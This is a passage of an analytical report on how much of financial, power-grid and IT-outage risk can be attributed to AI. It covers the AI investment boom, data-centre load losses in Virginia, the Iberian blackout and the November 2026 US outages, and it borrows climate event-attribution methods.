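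Recent history supports the case for monitoring vulnerabilities. The IMF notes that in a few years the financial system absorbed a pandemic, a surge in inflation and Russia's war in Ukraine. Few people in 2019 would have listed all three as likely triggers, but well-capitalised banks were better prepared for each.

Supervisors still consider shocks, since a stress test has to assume that something bad happens. The Federal Reserve (2021) says it uses its assessment of vulnerabilities to help design stress-test scenarios, which become harsher as financial imbalances grow. The assessment also informs its decisions about extra capital that large banks may have to hold when the risk of unusual losses is high.

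Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that policies may prevent crises only by making finance more expensive the rest of the time. CFi.CN reports that the Bank of England plans to reduce capital requirements for some domestic banks even as it warns about AI finance. Its view that UK banks have been resilient may justify the reduction, but the affected banks will have less capital to absorb losses if the warning proves right.

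### When the boom builds the weakness

Shocks are easiest to separate from vulnerabilities when the two have different origins, as when a storm hits a badly built house. The AI boom may be producing both a shock and a vulnerability. Expectations of large profits raise the price of AI shares and make it easier to borrow for data centres. The borrowed money becomes revenue for chip makers, which seems to confirm the expectations. Vamvakidis and Wu report that hyperscalers are borrowing more and that investors are borrowing to buy AI shares. If profits then disappoint, the shock will come when companies and investors are already carrying debt they took on because of the earlier optimism.

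In April 2026, the IMF warned that a prolonged war in the Middle East could slow AI investment and hurt companies that relied on circular financing, but said the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". Six months later, it listed an AI-driven correction among its three main risks.

An invented example shows how this complicates the calculation of AI's share. Without the boom, there is a 4 percent chance each year of a large market fall, and one in 20 of those falls becomes a crisis. The boom doubles the chance of a fall to 8 percent, and the debt it creates raises the share of falls that become crises to one in eight.

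| Situation | Annual chance of a large fall | Share that become crises | Annual chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI boom | 4% | 1 in 20 | 0.2% |
| The boom's debts, but no AI-triggered falls | 4% | 1 in 8 | 0.5% |
| The whole AI boom | 8% | 1 in 8 | 1.0% |

An analyst who removes only the market falls that AI triggers will attribute half of the risk to AI. Removing the whole boom, including its debts, raises that share to 80 percent. The difference, 0.3 percentage points of risk, comes from crises that something else triggers, such as a jump in bond yields, but that would have been ordinary market falls without the money borrowed for AI.

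The 80 percent could be too high, however, because investors might have borrowed to buy something else without the AI boom. A few years after the dot-com crash, they were investing heavily in mortgages. AI investment has also supported economic growth, so companies and governments might be weaker without it.

AI borrowing may contribute even to the trigger that looks least connected with AI. The Bank of England thinks this borrowing may be helping to push up interest rates worldwide, and Hou reports that AI companies' bonds may be competing with government bonds for investors. Higher yields lower the value of AI shares and of the bonds that other borrowers use as collateral. They also make it more expensive for indebted governments to support the economy after a shock, which could make any crisis worse.

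Reducing vulnerabilities still makes sense in these conditions, but supervisors have to watch the AI industry to see where vulnerabilities are forming. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limiting leverage in AI and private credit, partly through capital requirements and limits on concentrated bank lending to them. Those limits would help whether the shock came from AI profits or bond yields.

Propping up AI share prices to prevent a crash could make a later crisis more severe if high prices encourage investors to keep borrowing.

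## What part could AI play in a large power blackout?

Power grids, like banks, can turn a small local failure into a very large one. Large blackouts are common enough for engineers to count and measure, so the evidence on triggers and weaknesses is better for grids than for finance.

### How a local fault spreads

When a power line has a fault, such as a short circuit or a broken wire, protective equipment disconnects it within a fraction of a second. The power it was carrying immediately shifts to other lines. If one of those then carries more than its limit, its protective equipment disconnects it too, which puts still more load on the rest.

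Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). When the city uses 180 MW, each line carries 60. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each and the city keeps its power. When the city uses 210 MW, each line carries 70, still well below its limit. But if one fails, the other two have to carry 105 each. One of them disconnects, the last has to carry all 210 MW, and the city loses power. The same fault causes a blackout in the second case because the lines have too little spare capacity.

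Operators try to run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line or power plant, a rule called N-1. Trouble often starts when a second failure occurs before they have adjusted to the first. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes such a case. A broken wire took out a 400-kilovolt line, and the area also lost some generation unexpectedly. Within a couple of minutes, other lines were increasingly overloaded and a 220-kilovolt line disconnected. The area's two remaining links to the grid then disconnected, leaving it as an electrical island with too little generation. Automatic equipment cut off some customers to balance supply and demand, but the island still collapsed.

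Voltage changes can also spread a failure. Generators and computers disconnect themselves when the voltage strays too far from normal, and each disconnection changes the voltage for everything still connected.

AI could contribute in three ways. Attackers could use it to break into a grid company's computers, grid companies could use it to run the grid, and the data centres that run AI use a great deal of electricity.

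### Attackers and control rooms

Attackers have caused power cuts without modern AI. In December 2015 intruders took remote control of computers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers for one to six hours. A US government team that visited Ukraine concluded that remote intrusions had caused the outages. The attackers had stolen staff passwords months earlier. They also wiped some of the companies' computers, but crews went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand.

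That attack took skilled people months to prepare. AI could reduce the skill and time needed, but the damage also depends on what the attacker disconnects. The breakers in that attack served local networks, so the failure did not cascade. To black out a country, an attacker would have to disconnect something the rest of the grid could not run without, or several things at once. N-1 planning offers little protection against several simultaneous losses, and an attacker, unlike a storm, can choose a day when spare capacity is low.

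Control-room software can also fail without an attacker. The US–Canadian task force on the August 2003 blackout found that alarm software at an Ohio utility had stopped working, so its operators did not realise that power lines were going out of service. Dobson, Carreras and Newman put the loss at 61,800 MW, in an area with 50 million people. An AI system that helped run a grid could create a similar vulnerability if operators depended on it and it failed unnoticed. Such a system could also respond faster than people can. Both effects are plausible, but there is much less evidence about them than about AI's demand for power.

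### Data centres that disconnect together

On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrestor, which protects a line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, an area with a high concentration of data centres. The line's automatic controls repeatedly switched it back on in case the fault had cleared. The fault remained, so voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds. Protective equipment worked correctly and ended each dip in less than a tenth of a second, but the grid still lost about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

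The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated the incident. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that data centres switch to backup power when the voltage dips, and many switch back once it recovers. But some count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. In this incident, the first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

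A sudden loss of demand is a problem because generators then produce more power than customers use, which raises the frequency and voltage. This time the frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz. The voltage rose to 7 percent above normal before operators brought it down, and no blackout followed.

The failed arrestor was a very ordinary trigger. The grid was vulnerable because a large block of demand would disconnect on the same signal, much as funds using the same trading model might all sell at once.

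It is less clear how much of that vulnerability came from AI. NERC found that data centres made up all of the lost load, but did not separate their AI work from their other computing. Cryptocurrency mines and oil and gas sites have disconnected in similar ways, and NERC announced a separate review of the mines in January 2026 (NERC, 2026). Wind and solar farms had the same problem earlier, according to PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States. AI's growing demand for computing is enlarging a weakness that already existed.

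Engineers also disagree about what was to blame. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu says that data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. According to a commentary in POWER Magazine, the problem was instead a lack of coordination between two protection schemes, because the data centres' counters did not allow for how utilities normally switch a line back on. Changing either scheme would probably have kept most of the 1,260 MW connected, so both pass the removal test.

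A larger event two years later gives Bernabeu's view more support. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure disabled another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. PJM describes a single, correctly cleared fault, without the series of dips that had set off the counters in 2024. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the voltage, and the higher voltage caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, or almost 4 percent. It was the largest event of this kind in PJM's history, two and a half times the size of those in July 2024 and February 2025.

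Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the grid had no significant reliability problems. The second wave is still worrying because those data centres were reacting to other data centres leaving the grid, which is how a cascade begins.

AI data centres could also trigger a blackout. The chips in a large training run work in step, so their power use can rise and fall together. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in 2025 that such swings could "cause physical damage" to grid infrastructure. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes sudden load losses and significant oscillations that develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

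### From advice to rules

After several load losses that planning studies had not predicted, NERC sent grid companies an alert in September 2025 recommending practices to follow. The replies showed that companies generally lacked sufficient procedures, according to NERC's second alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). That alert, issued on 4 May 2026 at NERC's highest level, set out seven "essential actions" for grid companies. But companies face no penalty for failing to carry them out, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

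On 16 July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator, ordered NERC to write enforceable standards, with the first phase due by the end of 2026. The largest disconnection came six days later. PJM says the first phase will not require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, and expects that requirement in 2027.

The draft rules cover computing sites that use at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Thirty sites of 49 MW would each fall below that limit, but together they would use almost as much power as the grid lost in July 2024. NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC expects summer peak demand to rise by 24 percent over the next decade, mostly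 because of data centres (Construction Owners, *NERC Issues Rare Level 3 Alert Over Data Center Load Risks*).

### The Iberian blackout

A cascade driven by voltage can spread much further, even without AI. On 28 April 2025 more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. A panel of 49 European experts investigated, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, "not a single root cause", and does not list AI among them.

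The voltage rose too high. Generators and devices called shunt reactors normally hold it down by absorbing "reactive power", which moves back and forth in the lines without doing useful work. In the half hour before the blackout, power flows had oscillated across the grid. Operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes what happened next.

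| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power, so the voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:17–18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
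| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The plants disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage. But they had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest. Automatic systems cut off customers as intended, but their designers had planned mainly for a shortage of generation.

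The panel found several vulnerabilities:

- Spain let the voltage on its main grid reach 435 kilovolts, while some generators had to stay connected only up to that same level.
- Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, as Spanish rules allowed.
- Some conventional plants absorbed less than they should have, and faced no financial penalty for it.
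- Operators switched shunt reactors by hand, and about 42 percent of the reactors' capacity was not connected at 12:32.
- Some generators' protective equipment disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules permitted.

None of the factors would have caused the collapse alone. The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia, the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the European grid. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects two explanations some commentators had given, low inertia and too much renewable energy. Renewable plants did contribute through the way they controlled voltage.

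The panel could describe these vulnerabilities much more precisely than the trigger. In the final minute, 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected for unknown reasons. The panel said that missing fault recordings prevented it from finding out why some generators disconnected before the blackout, as quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026). The grid had passed its N-1 checks that morning, according to Digital Substation. Even so, it had so little margin that fairly ordinary changes in output were enough to trigger the blackout.

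### How often should large blackouts happen?

*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) notes that the press blames a "perfect storm" even when the data show that extreme blackouts should occur occasionally. News coverage of the Iberian blackout also made it sound like a freak event, calling it the result of a "perfect storm of multiple factors" (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026).

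In NERC's records for 1984 to 2006, the chance that a blackout in western North America exceeds a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size over a wide range, so doubling the size about halves the frequency. At the rates in those records, 200 years would bring 441 blackouts larger than 500 MW, 243 larger than 1,000 MW, and 18 larger than 10,000 MW, or about one of the largest kind every 11 years.

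Very large blackouts would be much rarer without this "heavy tail". If the frequency of blackouts kept falling by the same proportion with every extra 500 MW as it does between 500 and 1,000 MW, one larger than 10,000 MW would occur about once in 38,000 years.

Rare blackouts therefore account for much of the risk. Larger blackouts also tend to last longer, so Carreras and colleagues assumed that cost rises with size to the power of 1.5. This would make the expected cost of blackouts above 1,000 MW about 12 times that of blackouts between 100 and 1,000 MW. If cost rises only in proportion to size, the ratio is less than three. The exact ratio is very uncertain, but the larger blackouts have the higher expected cost under both assumptions.

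The timing of blackouts was consistent with triggers that arrive at random, at a rate that changes slowly over the years. Weron and Simonsen argued in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* that the gaps between blackouts did not fit random triggers. Carreras and colleagues replied that the mismatch comes from assuming that the rate of triggers is constant.

### Can preventing small blackouts make large ones likelier?

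Researchers disagree about why blackout sizes have a heavy tail. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) compared 15 years of blackouts with a computer model of a sandpile. Falling grains steepen the pile until one more grain can cause an avalanche of almost any size. Avalanches make the pile less steep, so it stays close to the point of collapse. This behaviour is called self-organised criticality, and the blackout data had statistical patterns similar to the model's.

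*Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) suggests how a grid could behave this way. Spare capacity shrinks as demand grows and companies try to get more use out of existing lines. Blackouts then prompt upgrades that restore some of it. Over time the grid settles near the point where large cascades become possible.

If so, a measure that stops small blackouts without adding capacity could backfire. In the city with three lines, better protection against faults might let demand grow from 180 to 210 MW without anyone noticing that the grid could no longer survive the loss of a line. Dobson and colleagues warn that some ways of suppressing small blackouts "could ultimately increase the risk of large blackouts".

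This warning rests mainly on models. If past blackouts lead to upgrades that affect later ones, the historical record should show some long-term memory. Carreras and colleagues tested for this in 2016 using the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 when there is no memory. For power lost, they found 0.60 in the eastern grid, which suggests a mild effect, but 0.46 in the western grid. The western grid has a heavy tail too, so the tail alone is weak evidence for the theory.

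Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, propose a simpler explanation: blackout sizes follow city sizes. A few cities are much larger than the rest, and when a grid breaks into islands, the shortage in an island depends mostly on its largest city. In their simulations, blackout sizes had a heavy tail when city sizes did, but not when city sizes were more even. Their model of the German grid was too small to reproduce the heavy tail, but at moderate loading nearly 98 percent of its blackouts involved only one break in the network, which fits their explanation better than one based on a long chain of small failures.

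Nesti and colleagues' model does not link small blackouts to later upgrades, so it gives no reason to fear that preventing small blackouts will cause large ones. But it also makes upgrades look less useful. In their formula, reducing the loading factor from 0.9 to 0.7 would make very large blackouts only about 29 percent less frequent, assuming the network still breaks in the same places. They suggest spending more on local generation and storage, which would help customers get through a blackout whatever caused it.

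### Blocking one kind of trigger

Suppose AI-assisted attacks came to make up one in 20 triggers on the western grid, and every trigger was equally likely to cause a very large blackout. If such blackouts occurred every 11 years on average, preventing all of the attacks would lengthen the average interval to only about 11.6 years, because storms, broken wires and failed arrestors would continue as before.

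But deliberate attacks may be more dangerous than the average trigger. If each attack were ten times as likely as another trigger to cause a very large blackout, attacks would account for just over a third of those blackouts, and preventing them would extend the wait from 11 years to nearly 17. Protecting grids from attackers could therefore be well worth the cost even if attacks remain a small share of all triggers.

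It would have done nothing about the data-centre disconnections of July 2024 and July 2026, both of which began with equipment failures. Requiring data centres to stay connected through brief voltage dips would help whether the dip came from a broken part, a storm or an attacker.

If Dobson and colleagues are right that small blackouts prompt upgrades, blocking triggers could also slow those upgrades. Near misses can provide some of the same warning. Neither Virginia event caused a blackout, but the first led to NERC's review, and PJM (2026) proposed new requirements for data centres within seven weeks of the second. The Iberian panel recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation, so that they can correct faulty settings before they contribute to a blackout.

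## How can one tell afterwards whether AI caused an event?

The experts who investigated the Iberian blackout could not explain some of the early disconnections because fault recordings were missing. Finding the cause is even harder when AI might be involved, because it may have acted several steps before the failure and left no trace in the system that failed. In November 2026, people began arguing about AI's role in a series of American technology outages before any inquiry had finished.

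Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the main failures.

| Date | What failed | Explanation so far |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 November (reports differ) | Microsoft's email and workplace tools | A defect in a network fix from the summer, plus heavy traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Air traffic communications, which grounded flights nationwide | A flood of messages on an old network after an equipment upgrade |
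| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's online banking and payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | The internal classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance to fix flaws in the PHP programming language |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack. Microsoft also said that neither AI nor AI agents caused its outage.

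### Who blamed AI?

The most prominent accusation that AI caused the outages came from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, who told Fox News on 16 November, "I believe that it's the SI." SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, the theory came from a technology-industry contact whom Mullin would not name. The contact thought programs that write and repair their own code could overwhelm systems that cannot keep up. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated" and said he was 98 percent certain they were not a cyberattack.

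Gary Marcus, a retired professor and well-known critic of AI, told Lichtenberg that he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. He may be right about their candour, but a company that hides the cause of an outage could be hiding an ordinary mistake as easily as one caused by AI, so his doubt doesn't favour either explanation.

*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Senator Chuck Schumer pointed to the timing of the outages, calling them "too coincidental" to be business as usual. He wanted a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the assumption that they were routine.

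Figures from Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints about online services, help in judging how surprising the timing was. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that the site received nearly 6 million US complaints in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But the previous 30 days had seen only three major outages, compared with a typical five. Both figures can be right because the first counts complaints, and a failure at a company as large as Microsoft produces a great many of them.

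If major outages arrive at random, at an average of five every 30 days, about a quarter of 30-day periods will have three or fewer. About 5 percent of five-day periods will have three or more, or roughly four of the 73 in a year. A cluster like the one in November could therefore occur without a common cause.

However, the comparison is weaker evidence about AI's role than about whether the outages were a coincidence. The typical figure of five a month presumably comes from recent experience, when companies were already using AI to write code and find flaws. If AI had been adding one outage a month all along, that outage would already be included in the five.

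### The flight grounding

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had recently introduced SMART, an AI system that makes recommendations to controllers. On the evening of the grounding, someone asked Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy whether SMART could have contributed. "There's no possible way," Duffy said, because SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

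An argument from how systems are connected is useful because an outsider can check it without knowing what went wrong. But this one had a gap, because the failure began in the telecommunications network that carries data between sites, and a program could in principle overload that network without touching STARS or ERAM. Tracing the flood of messages to its source provides much better evidence.

L3Harris, the contractor that operates the network, gave its account on 30 November. It blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, the devices that direct traffic across a network, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre cable. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, adds the FAA's version of the sequence:

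1. On a Friday afternoon, technicians upgraded equipment at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas.
2. The upgrade set off about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.
3. These flooded the network and destabilised its older equipment.

Radar feeds and communications with aircraft then became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres. The FAA stopped nearly all departures for more than four hours, and the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

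The parties still disagree about whose fault it was. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the newly installed device, says the device isn't a router and worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it. Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, told Congress on 1 December that there had been a bad installation and a bad configuration. He also described a design flaw that nobody noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time". According to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry told the Washington Post that investigators had made no final determination.

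The contractor, the manufacturer and Duffy all have something at stake. The two companies want to avoid blame, and Duffy is asking Congress for another $50 billion, partly to modernise air traffic control. But both companies could have deflected blame by pointing to a misbehaving government AI tool, and neither did. That is some evidence that SMART was not the cause. It is weaker evidence that nobody used AI to prepare the faulty configuration, because that would have been embarrassing to admit.

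On the published evidence, the grounding would have happened without AI. The upgrade was the trigger, and a design flaw in an old network was the vulnerability. The FAA had installed 68 similar devices without trouble, so the device alone was not enough to cause the failure. The FAA also had about 1,500 copper-to-fibre conversions still to do, so cancelling that Friday's work might only have led to a later failure at another site. People suspected the new AI tool, although a more recent change had taken place that afternoon.

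### From a flaw to a failed restart

AI's connection to the NSA outage is better documented, though indirect. The reported chain is that AI finds flaws in software, organisations hurry to install the fixes, and the changes break old systems.

The NSA said only that its network had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" (Toropin and Tucker, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after October's PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". Multiple sources gave the same explanation, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Matishak wrote that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw. But Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI helped to find the PHP flaws, which agrees with the October accounts of audits using OpenAI and Google models.

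The evidence is weaker for the banks. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that hurried fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems. The Sun's report relies on three unnamed people. According to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, also linked both outages to botched patches. That may not be independent confirmation, because Warner's office could have heard the claim in the same private talks.

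Chase has publicly said only that the problem was a bug in an on-premises hardware system. An FBI official traced it to software the bank had released earlier that day, which could have been a security fix or something unrelated. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, found that the problems centred on Chase's customers and on people at other banks who were trying to pay them or receive money from them, so this was not a case of several banks failing separately.

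Companies do face general pressure to patch their software. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a count by the security firm Qualys cited in Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). One security executive told Reuters that companies often install emergency patches in core systems within hours, without full testing. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to work on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff.

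### One chain, opposite headlines

Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, used the same Washington Sun report as Stanciuc and described the same sequence of events. Someone who read only Tangermann's headline would think AI had caused the outages, while someone who read only Stanciuc's would learn that rushed repairs had caused them. Reuters also blamed patches in its headline and left out AI. The day before, Fortune had run Lichtenberg's article under a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets "under attack from rogue AI", although the article reported that the FAA, Microsoft and Chase had given other explanations.

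Asking what would have happened without AI at each link gives a more useful answer than either kind of headline. For the NSA, the case with the best evidence, it looks like this:

| Link | Without AI | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the PHP flaws | They might have stayed hidden for years | Fairly good, since several reports describe AI's part in the search |
| The agency hurries to install the fix | A critical flaw that people had found would also have needed a quick fix, though attackers without AI might have left more time for testing | Weak |
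| Some systems fail to restart | The same systems might have failed at some later restart | Weak, since the NSA gave no details |

The second link is weaker than most of the coverage implied. The NSA's network failed 27 days after PHP's developers released their emergency fixes, during what the agency called scheduled work. Four weeks may still be too little time for a large classified network, but nobody has shown that the agency skipped tests it would otherwise have run.

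If the first link holds, AI was probably necessary for the outage on 17 November, because without the discovery there would have been no PHP patch to install. It is much less clear that the NSA would have avoided such an outage over the next few years without the discovery. The flaws would also still be open. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but much less so than a collapse.

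### How climate scientists handle the same problem

Even a complete account of the NSA outage would not show whether AI is making such outages more common. Climate scientists have a similar difficulty with heatwaves and floods, which happened long before industrial emissions. They usually can't say that warming caused a particular heatwave in the sense that there would have been none without it. Instead they estimate how much warming changed the odds, a method called event attribution. In outline it has four steps:

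1. Define a class of event, such as a July in a given region at least as hot as the one that just occurred.
2. Estimate the chance of such an event in the present climate, p₁, from weather records and computer simulations.
3. Estimate its chance in a climate without the emissions, p₀, usually by running the simulations again with lower levels of greenhouse gases.
4. Compare the two. The ratio p₁/p₀ shows how many times likelier the event has become, and 1 − p₀/p₁ is the attributable fraction.

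Stott, Stone and Allen applied this approach in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003* (2004). They found it very likely that human influence had at least doubled the risk of a summer that hot, which means an attributable fraction of at least half.

The first step can define the class of events too narrowly or too broadly. Heatwaves with exactly the same temperatures on the same days, for example, would be so rare in either climate that no one could estimate the two chances. A very broad class would include events that have little to do with the one people are asking about.

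### The Russian heatwave of 2010

In the summer of 2010, an extraordinary heatwave in western Russia contributed to tens of thousands of deaths. Two groups of scientists then published explanations that seemed to contradict each other.

*Was There a Basis for Anticipating the 2010 Russian Heat Wave?* (Dole, Hoerling and colleagues, 2011) concluded that the heat was mainly natural. An area of high pressure had stayed over the region for weeks and blocked cooler weather, and the paper found no significant long-term warming in the region's July temperatures before 2010. *Increase of Extreme Events in a Warming World* (Rahmstorf and Coumou, 2011) estimated a roughly 80 percent probability that Moscow's July heat record would not have occurred without warming. It calculated that the local warming trend had multiplied the expected number of heat records in the latest decade by five, so four in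 five of those records would not be expected without the trend.

Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012) showed in *Reconciling Two Approaches to Attribution of the 2010 Russian Heat Wave* that both conclusions could be right, because one was about the heatwave's size and the other about its frequency. They compared large sets of simulations for the 1960s and the 2000s. Most of the extra heat in 2010 came from natural variation, but a heatwave of that size had become more frequent, from about once in 99 years in the 1960s to about once in 33 years in the 2000s. This increase gives an attributable fraction of 67 percent relative to the 1960s, a decade that already had some warming.

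A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose July temperatures vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C, and one July is 5°C hotter than the old average. In the old climate, a July at least that hot comes about once in 161 years. If the climate warms by 1°C, the same temperature is only 4°C above the new average, and a July at least that hot comes about once in 44 years. Warming supplied one of the five degrees, or 20 percent of the event's size, but it accounts for 73 percent of the frequency of such Julys in the new climate. Because extremes are rare, a small shift in the average can make them several times more frequent.

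The argument over the outages has the same structure. How long the NSA's network stayed down depended on the network itself. Matishak's source said logging in put the most strain on the system, so the agency staggered its employees' arrival even after the network was working again. An engineer who studies the size of the outage will reasonably blame old systems. AI may have added almost nothing to the outage's size and still be making such failures more frequent by increasing the number of patches that could trigger one.

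Calculating that share from the number of patches would probably overstate it. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had the same small chance of causing an outage, 88 percent of the outages from the October update would be due to the growth since 2025. But a company installs those fixes as one package, and a package with eight times as many fixes is probably not eight times as likely to break something. AI may not be responsible for all of the growth either. Downdetector also counted fewer major outages than usual in the 30 days to mid-November, which is hard to reconcile with a large rise in failures from patches, although one month is too short to be conclusive.

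### What investigators would need

Event attribution works for heatwaves because scientists have several things that people who investigate AI incidents mostly lack.

| Requirement | Heatwaves | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A long record of similar events | More than a century of temperature readings in many places | A few years, during which both the AI and the systems around it have changed |
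| Measurements of the suspected cause | Greenhouse gas levels, which anyone can look up | Companies seldom publish which code AI wrote, or why they installed a patch |
| A way to estimate the world without it | Physical models that scientists have tested against past weather | No tested model of how often software would fail without AI |
| A record of the times when nothing happened | Every ordinary July | Successful updates, which go mostly unreported |

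The last row is easy to overlook because, as the engineer Liz Fong-Jones told Walker, "No one notices when things go right." The FAA's 68 trouble-free devices show that the new equipment usually worked. Nobody has published equivalent figures for the PHP patch, such as how many organisations installed it and how many of their systems failed to restart.

Companies could fill some of these gaps cheaply. For each serious outage, they could record what had changed in the system beforehand, whether the change was a security fix and, if so, how the flaw was found. They could also record whether AI wrote or approved the change and which tests they skipped. If an AI agent acted on the system directly, investigators would also need a log of its actions, the exact model version, and the instructions and data it received.

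With the model and the logs, investigators could run the event again, which climate scientists cannot do. They could put the same model in a copy of the same situation a thousand times and count how often it took the harmful action, then do the same with an older model or an ordinary program. The result would depend on how accurate the copy was, and the test becomes impossible once the developer retires the model or the company deletes the logs.

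The best available evidence for indirect effects would probably come from comparing many updates. Suppose one in 1,000 carefully tested updates causes an outage, compared with three in 1,000 rushed ones. Researchers would need about 8,000 updates of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Large companies install that many, so the study is feasible if they share their records. Even then, researchers would learn only that two thirds of the outages after rushed updates were due to the rush. They could not tell which ones from the comparison alone.

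Investigators of a rare catastrophe have no such numbers to compare. They would have to trace the mechanism step by step, as the FAA and its contractor did with the flood of messages from Arkansas, which they can do only if the relevant logs survive.

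## Does blaming AI change which protections get funded?

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin may have been wrong to blame AI for the November outages, but that mistake would do little harm unless somebody acted on it. The more serious worry is that officials and donors who think AI is the main danger may pay for safeguards on AI models and neglect duller work, such as patching software, screening DNA orders and making banks hold more capital.

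That worry combines three claims:

1. People misjudge how much of a risk comes from AI.
2. Money follows the misjudgement.
3. The result is more risk than another use of the same money would leave.

People could misjudge AI's part without this affecting budgets, and budgets could change without increasing risk. The coverage of the November outages is fairly good evidence that people do misjudge AI's part, sometimes overestimating it and sometimes underestimating it. There is much less evidence that these mistakes affect budgets, and hardly any on how much extra risk results.

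### What a wrong estimate costs

Safeguards on AI models make one trigger rarer (trigger-side mitigation), while patching repairs or contains the weakness whatever the trigger (vulnerability-side mitigation). A government that misjudges AI's share of the risk may fund the less useful of the two.

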